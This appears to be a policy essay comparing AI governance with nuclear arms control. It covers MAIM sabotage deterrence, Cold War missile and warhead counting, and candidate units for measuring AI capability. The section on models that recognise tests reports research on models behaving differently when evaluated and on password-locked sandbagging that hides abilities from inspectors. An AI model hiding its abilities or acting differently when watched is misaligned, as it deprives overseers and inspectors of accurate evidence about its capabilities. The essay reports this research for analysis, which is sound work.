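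### Can sabotage make exposure equal?

Nuclear weapons made losing and winning a war almost equally bad. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to do something similar for a race to superintelligence. Their proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power could wreck the other's most dangerous AI projects. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents.
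2. Its rivals could not trust a promise not to do so. They would also suffer if it lost control.
3. They would therefore prefer to sabotage the project while they still could.
4. They have the means. Frontier AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, on companies with weak security, and on fragile supplies of chips.
5. Each country expects its own bid for superintelligence to fail for these reasons, so it does not make one.

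Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. These steps would give the other side chances to back down. Countries would also have to leave their AI projects somewhat vulnerable, much as the superpowers left their cities undefended under the ABM Treaty.

Nuclear weapons left people equally exposed, but MAIM puts AI projects at risk, and countries have different amounts to lose. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that the nuclear comparison is loose. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM a country must act before its rival's AI project succeeds. They therefore think most criticism based on the assumptions of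 mutual assured destruction misses the point.

#### Red lines

Everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask how much progress China would tolerate before it acted. If the United States advanced in small enough steps, no single step would seem worth a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that when AI gets better at programming in general, it also gets better at AI research.

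Hendrycks and Khoja draw a red line at a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, leaving time to intervene. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

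Vagueness may well deter a country from an obvious attack on a power grid, but it is less likely to stop a company from repeating last month's work with a slightly better model. It is also hard to detect when someone has crossed the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. METR had inside access to Anthropic and still could not be sure whether the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less.

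Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade countries to accept them. MIRI calls this circular because a government can't credibly threaten sabotage without knowing that a rival has crossed the line, and it would need the inspections to know that. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

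#### Attribution

A government can usually tell who has fired a missile at it, but it may never learn whether a failed training run was sabotaged, or by whom. Wildeford and Delaney count this as an important difference from nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur would be.

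This answers only part of the objection. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. If engineers in the rival country think they have a faulty power supply, they will repair it and carry on. If they blame the wrong country, that country may face a confrontation it did nothing to start.

#### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that an American superintelligence was a smaller risk than the war it could start by attacking, and its threat to attack would then not be believable.

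Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race creates this danger with or without their proposal. They argue that because countries will be tempted to attack, it is better if they have discussed their limits and have milder steps to take before missile strikes. This argument supports discussing limits more strongly than it supports relying on threats, especially if the milder forms of sabotage stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

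Sabotage might also be too weak to deter anyone. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A sabotaged AI developer could continue from a saved copy of its model. In the game, suppose sabotage always comes before either victory or disaster, and the racing state loses 2 if its attempt fails. At p = 1 percent, racing alone would still be worthwhile unless sabotage succeeded more than about 82 percent of the time. Threatening more than the AI project would deter rivals better but would also be more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival, because the rival would have to divert money from research to protection.

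Delaney's later review of the debate treats MAIM as a forecast with three parts. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would respond with enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but three equal estimates would each have to be about 80 percent to bring the combined probability to 50 percent.

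Other RAND researchers want to make losing the AI race less frightening, rather than prevent anyone from winning it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival develops, without trying to win the race or slow it. A country that expected to survive losing would have less reason to take risks to win. But such preparation would do little against a superintelligence that nobody controlled, and a government that felt safe from its rival's AI might also worry less about the dangers of its own.

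## How did counting weapons give rivals a common picture?

A government needs to know roughly how many weapons a rival has before it can decide how much to fear them. In the late 1950s the American government did not know how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had, and its guesses were far too high.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and in October the same kind of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies spent the next four years estimating how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. The figures below come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains a 1968 review by an official, Howard Stoertz, and from two declassified estimates from the U.S. State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile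 Forces* and the *National Intelligence Estimate* for 1963.

| When the agencies made the estimate | Date it referred to | Soviet intercontinental launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles possible |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 |
| October 1963 | October 1963 | 105–120 |

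The forecast of 140 to 200 launchers was about six to twenty times too high, and even the figure of 10 to 25 was somewhat too high. By then, politicians had compared the forecasts with American plans, and Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap" between them.

The agencies knew a good deal about the missile itself because they could monitor Soviet test flights, but they knew very little about how many the factories were making or where the army was putting them. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, admitted that the evidence was so poor that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the missile seemed too dangerous to leave out. When they found no launch sites, they attributed this to Soviet secrecy and estimated the numbers from what they thought a sensible Soviet government would build. But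 Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one.

Photographs corrected the mistake. American U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, an American aircraft caught a parachuting capsule of film from Corona, the first successful spy satellite. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had good photographs of more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. Analysts also knew what to look for, because launch pads at the Soviet test range closely resembled those in the field. Many of the suspected sites turned out to be empty.

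The Air Force, which was buying missiles of its own, still maintained that the Soviets had about 50 launchers in 1961 and would have 250 by mid-1963. The other agencies' forecast for 1963 was about right. Unlike their predecessors, they could count launch sites under construction, and because a site took well over a year to build, the count let them predict the force two years ahead.

### What satellites could and could not see

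Missile launchers and heavy bombers were easier to count than nuclear warheads. Missile silos were large, fixed holes with concrete lids. Shipyards finished their submarines in open water, where the hatches on each deck showed how many missiles the submarine could fire. Heavy bombers needed long runways and mostly stood in the open beside them. A warhead, however, was small enough to fit on a lorry, and no camera could see it once it was under the nose of a missile.

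In 1972, SALT I therefore counted launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the land-based figures, and the submarine figures also appear in the agreement's protocol.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

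A country could add submarine tubes only by scrapping older launchers. The United States had 54 ageing Titan missiles it could scrap, which would let it go from 656 tubes to 710.

The agreement gives no totals for land-based missiles. It banned work on new fixed launchers after 1 July 1972, and 1,618 was an American count of what the Soviet Union already had. Soviet negotiators never supplied their own count. According to a well-known story from the talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know about them.

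Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", a euphemism for the spy satellites and similar equipment each used to check that the other was keeping the agreement. They also promised not to deliberately hide their weapons from this equipment. Twelve years after shooting down the U-2, the Soviet Union had formally accepted that the United States would photograph it from space. American negotiators also wanted to ban intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers, because these would be hard to count. They failed, and could only declare that deploying such missiles would go against the agreement's aims.

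### The SALT II data base

For the SALT II treaty of 1979, the Soviet Union finally gave its own numbers. When the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semyonov agreed to hand over such data, he is said to have told his American counterpart that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 land-based launchers, 950 submarine tubes and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. The United States declared 1,054 land-based launchers, 656 submarine tubes and 573 heavy bombers, a total of 2,283.

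The figures were useful because they showed that both sides meant the same thing by a "launcher" or a "heavy bomber", even though American intelligence learned little new from them. If the two sides' totals had differed, negotiators could have looked for the reason before anyone suspected cheating.

SALT II also had to account for missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Satellites could not show which missiles had them, so the negotiators used a counting rule, an agreement on how many weapons a visible object counts as. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for older missiles looked so much like silos for newer ones that the treaty counted them all as silos for multiple-warhead missiles.

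The US Senate never approved SALT II, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

### How New START counted warheads

The 1991 START I treaty counted a set number of warheads for each missile of a given type, regardless of how many it actually carried. New START, which took effect in 2011, was more exact. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile, which are cones that each protect one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.

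New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

To make these numbers believable, the two countries exchanged data twice a year, gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, and notified each other of changes. Each could also make eighteen inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its cones, which the hosts could cover. Inspectors also checked undeployed weapons at storage and repair sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in systems of this kind.

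Bombers were the exception to the exact counting, because each one counted as a single warhead however many weapons it could carry. A force of 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles with four each, and 60 bombers that can each carry 16 weapons would count as 1,420 warheads, but with its bombers fully loaded it would have 2,320.

| | Number | Warheads under the treaty | Warheads it could deliver |
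|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 240 | 960 | 960 |
| Bombers | 60 | 60 | 960 |
| Total | 700 | 1,420 | 2,320 |

This force is 130 warheads under the treaty's limit, but it could deliver 900 more than the treaty counts. In peacetime the treaty slightly overcounts, because American and Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. On an ordinary day the force would have 1,360 warheads in place, all on missiles. An essay critical of the treaty, New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement*, argued that because of the bomber rule, New START might not reduce deployed warheads at all.

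Defenders of the rule usually argue that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets. The rule also meant that inspectors did not have to settle how many weapons a bomber would carry in a war. An inaccurate rule can still be useful in a treaty if both sides get the same answer when they apply it.

### What the counts missed

In 1972 the Soviet Union had 2,358 missile launchers, counting its silos and existing submarine tubes, and the United States had 1,710. But the United States had far more bombers and roughly twice as many warheads. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal totals, and Congress asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed in principle to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers combined, which made it more important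 to decide which weapons counted toward the limit.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about a Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire. The Soviet Union said it was a medium-range aircraft, while American critics pointed out that it could reach the United States if refuelled in the air. American cruise missiles were just as hard to count, because they were small and a nuclear one could look exactly like a conventional one. A secret American paper from the mid-1970s, *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, proposed leaving the Backfire and cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range unlimited for the time being. In 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, assured President Carter that the Soviet Union would not build more than 30 Backfires a year, and the bomber stayed outside the treaty's totals.

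Accuracy caused a more serious dispute. Under a standard rule of thumb, a warhead's effect on a hardened silo is proportional to its explosive yield to the two-thirds power, divided by the square of its miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, so a missile could become much more dangerous to silos without changing anything a treaty counted. In the late 1970s, American hawks warned that large, accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American silos in a first strike. American intelligence had overrated the accuracy of those missiles, which it could not observe directly and had to infer from test flights. It had once overrated the number of Soviet missiles for a similar reason.

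Soviet missiles were generally larger than American ones and could lift more or heavier warheads, a difference that a count of launchers did not capture. The negotiators closed this one gap by limiting "throw-weight", roughly the load a missile could carry to its target. START I limited the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles to 3,600 tonnes, according to the text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*.

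The long-range treaties did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. SALT II also left out the Soviet SS-20s aimed at Western Europe. Short-range weapons are also hard to count. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, explain that nearly all of Russia's launchers for them can also fire conventional weapons, so counting every launcher as nuclear would overstate the total. They estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads available for use. About 1,796 are deployed on long-range forces or kept at bomber bases, 810 are long-range warheads in storage, and 1,794 are for shorter-range weapons. New START's warhead limit applied only to the deployed long-range forces, so it left out more than half of the stockpile.

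Despite these gaps, the arguments of the 1970s were better than those of 1960, when Americans disagreed about whether hundreds of Soviet missiles existed. By 1979 hawks, doves and the Soviet government agreed on the number of silos. They still disagreed about who was ahead, because a country could lead in launchers, warheads or accuracy, and counting could not show which lead would matter most in a war. But a government that wanted a treaty could limit silos without settling that question.

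### After New START

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In the last official data, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. In early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation because of American support for Ukraine, and both countries stopped sharing data.

Satellites could still detect a large violation, but not a small one. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department could not be sure without inspectors to look under the nose cones.

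In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. That day, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). An American official later rejected Putin's offer and called New START a bad deal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

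Either country could exceed the limits fairly quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading stored warheads onto the missiles and bombers they already have. Loading the bombers would take days or weeks, the submarines many months and the land-based missiles years.

Talks on a replacement have hardly begun. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue with Washington (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable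 (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026) and proposed no limits on their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

Estimates are again replacing counts. In March 2026 the US military's Strategic Command said Russia had about 4,600 warheads, the first such total the American government had published in more than thirty years. Kristensen and colleagues then raised their estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons. They warn that official and outside estimators can end up citing each other, and that most public figures come from the American military, which tends to prefer worst-case numbers.

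## Can AI capability be counted the way warheads were?

A treaty on AI would need a unit to count, as SALT I needed the launcher. Two governments that agreed to hold back would have to set a limit, and each would want to check the other's total. There are at least five candidates for the unit. Benchmark scores and task lengths measure an AI system's capability. Training compute, chips and electrical power are resources developers use to produce that capability.

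| Unit | What it measures | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | How many of a fixed set of problems a model solves | Anyone can test a released model, but not one the developer keeps private |
| Task length | How long a person would need for tasks the model finishes half the time | The same, but the tests cost much more |
| Training compute | The arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model | What the developer publishes, or a rough estimate |
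| Chips | Capacity to train and run models | Sales, company accounts and trade records, but not smuggling |
| Data-centre power | The size of the sites where the chips run | Satellite images, building permits and grid connections |

Test scores and the length of tasks a model can complete are closer to what governments fear, but only someone with access to the model can measure them. Outsiders can see chips and data centers more easily, but learn less from them about what a model can do.

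### Benchmark scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar video games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The test could hardly distinguish between frontier models in March because they all failed, and by November it could no longer measure any improvement on the best score.

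Astra got its 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup is the software around a model, which can do things like pass it information and keep its notes. On the standard setup Astra scored 70.3 percent, less than the 79 percent that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. So OpenAI can claim the highest score, while Anthropic can claim the better one under equal conditions. The standard setup is fairer for ranking models. But someone who wanted to misuse Astra would build the best software they could, so the adapted run is better evidence of what they could do with it. A treaty that limited models to 80 percent on the standard setup would allow Astra, despite its 100 percent on the adapted one.

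Benchmark problems also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in 2024, tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models, gets lower scores on this benchmark than other evaluators do, probably because it uses different instructions and software and lets models write less.

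In CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gap between it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. DeepSeek's model may have trained on problems like the public ones, or PortBench may require skills that SWE-bench Verified does not.

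Even a benchmark that nobody has leaked may not measure the ability it is named for. Rendall and colleagues call assessments of AI capability "imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour, and frequently off target". They cite *Measuring What Matters* (2025), in which Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something vague, such as reasoning, and only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models.

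A high general score is also weak evidence of danger. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). About a week later, British and American government testers reported that it scored 32.2 percent on hacking, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

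The hacking estimate has a wide margin of error because CAISI based it on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If each task were scored pass or fail, a score of 32 percent would be uncertain by about 14 points either way. The 44-point gap is much larger than that, so Kimi K3 was probably much weaker at hacking than at web design.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a missile carries the same number of warheads whether or not an inspector is present. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra,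 which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew when OpenAI was evaluating it.

When a model can recognise a test, a low score on a test of dangerous skills is hard to interpret, because the model could be unable to do the task or could be holding back. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat on it, and models also mistake tests for real use or the reverse, as Claude did when it took real companies' computers for a simulation.

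A developer could also make a model deliberately underperform on tests. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that they could train a model to hide particular abilities until someone entered a password. A government could use the same method to pass an inspection. In related experiments, other researchers found that a little extra training on good answers often restored hidden abilities. Inspectors could try this, but they would need permission to retrain a rival's most valuable model.

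### Task length

The evaluator METR avoids some of these problems by measuring models in hours. It times skilled people on software tasks, has a model try the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts this length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Hours can be compared between 2023 and 2026, unlike percentages on two different tests. Task length is also relevant to danger because a model that can work alone for days could carry out more of a cyberattack or an AI research project without help.

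The scale has no upper limit, but measuring a model requires enough tasks that it can't already do. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to pay experts to spend days on each.

The result also depends on how reliable the model has to be and how much text it may process. METR has found that if a model must succeed 80 percent of the time, the length of the tasks it can handle falls to about a fifth. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the 80 percent standard for hacking tasks and lets each model process up to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that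 the length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. After a year, models would handle tasks 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one. Two newer models then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of an even faster trend.

Negotiators who based a limit on the November figure would have seen the figure go out of date within three months, whereas SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate.

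### Training compute

Training compute is more like a physical quantity. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the company gets 40 percent of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

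Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took about this much.

Some laws already use such totals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But a fixed ceiling weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match the model above two years later with a ninth of the compute, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Two countries that had agreed on a ceiling just below 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to keep that model out of reach could then both build its equivalent without breaking the agreement.

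Threefold is in line with the usual estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months among models from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range to the same training run.

| Time for the needed compute to halve | Compute needed two years later | Chips needed for 100 days |
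|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.1 × 10^26 | 30,000 |
| 8 months | 4.3 × 10^25 | 12,500 |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 5 months | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3,600 |

Newer data suggest that the pace could be even faster. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score. Grok 3 scored 138.7 on this index. In August 2025, six months after Grok 3 came out, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 139.6 with about a seventieth of the compute. One pair of models cannot establish a rate, and Grok 3 may have been unusually inefficient. Small models can also learn from the answers of larger ones, in which case some of the compute behind their ability is counted in the larger model's total.

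Baker recommends updating any compute threshold as methods improve. But a lower threshold covers many more developers, because few companies can gather 100,000 chips and many can gather 11,000.

Training compute predicts ability only loosely. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 and a Qwen3 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, both from July 2025, scored 147.4 and 145.3 on the index, although Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for Grok 4 "Speculative". A developer can also raise a model's ability without more training compute by letting it reason longer over each answer, which a cap on training compute would not limit.

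Outsiders know little about American training runs. Epoch AI lists the compute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro as "Unknown". During SALT, by contrast, the Soviet Union was the country that would not give its own numbers. Chinese companies often publish a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, because they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anyone can then estimate the training compute by multiplying those two figures together and then by six. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10^24.

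### Chips and data-centre power

Of the five units, chips are the most like warheads. They are physical objects, very few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them. Like launchers, they come in different types, so analysts convert them into a common unit, usually the number of H100s with the same computing power.

A count of chips shows how much computing a country could do, but not what the chips are used for. The same chips can train a dangerous model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The count is also incomplete. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If they cost $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for the training run worked out above. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and it is unclear which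 country's total should include them.

A data center's power equipment is easier to see from space. Including its share of server and cooling power, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A site that size needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph as they once photographed missile silos. Analysts can also watch the construction, often a year or more before the site opens.

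Photographs of a data centre cannot show what its chips are computing. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same substation can support more training each year. If efficiency tripled each year, the run that needed 140 megawatts would need about 16 after two years, and thousands of data centres are that size. A developer could also split a run between several sites. Power use is therefore good evidence about the largest projects as long as frontier training stays enormous, but it is of little help in detecting developers who are willing to stay two years behind.

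### How far behind is China?

Nobody has a satisfactory unit for AI capability, so people disagree about how far behind China is. At the start of December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* took each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked for the earliest closed model to match it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made a similar comparison for hacking. The table compares both with other estimates from 2025 and 2026.

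| Date | Source | What it compares | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Capabilities index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | CAISI's choice of tests, some private | 8 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | The same | DeepSeek's choice of tests | 2 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January | Capabilities index | 4 months on average |
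| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models | Task length, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

Some of these estimates measure the gap between open-weight and closed models. Analysts often treat this as the gap between Chinese and American models because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some American companies release open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

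The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. CAISI's two figures for DeepSeek differ in the same direction. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, though it is part of a government with a stake in the answer.

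Even with the same tests, estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones depend on how the gap is measured. Models come out at intervals, so the frontier rises in steps, and scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to handle this. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 320 in January and one that scores 340 in May, and a Chinese model scores 335 in July. The gap is two months if measured from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, and six months if measured from the one just below. A straight line between the two American models reaches 335 in April, which makes the gap three months. Raschka measures from the model above, which gives the shortest gap, while scaling01 prefers a smooth line.

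The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, and it is smallest on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the model it had matched had changed.

Other estimates use percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent. These percentages can't be compared directly with the eight-month estimate because the units differ. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading closed model scored 368, a gap of 8 percent that was also a gap of three months.

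A gap in percentage points also shrinks when the tests get easier. CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

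| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. If evaluators kept using the same tests while both countries improved at the same speed, the percentage gap would still close. This may explain part of the recent narrowing, but not all of it, because AISI found that the gap on hacking had also narrowed when measured in months. That gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

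The number of months that a point represents also varies. The four-month gap that Epoch AI reported in May equaled 8 points on its index. But a separate Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Closed models must have improved unusually fast just before the comparison.

The estimates put Chinese models between two and ten months behind American ones for most of 2026, with the longer figures coming from private tests and tests of hacking ability. This is a much smaller disagreement than the one over Soviet missiles in 1960, but it could still affect policy. An American government might feel able to pause for safety work if it believed it was eight months ahead, but not if it believed it was only two months ahead. The estimates also cover only released models. Raschka notes that developers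 may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which are the ones a rival government would most want to know about.

The ranking also changes quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical leader held it for about seven weeks.

### Were launchers any better?

Launchers were only a proxy for destructive power, but nuclear treaties could use them as a unit because both sides got the same count. By that standard, chips and electricity would be acceptable units for AI, and the contrast with nuclear weapons is smaller than people often claim.

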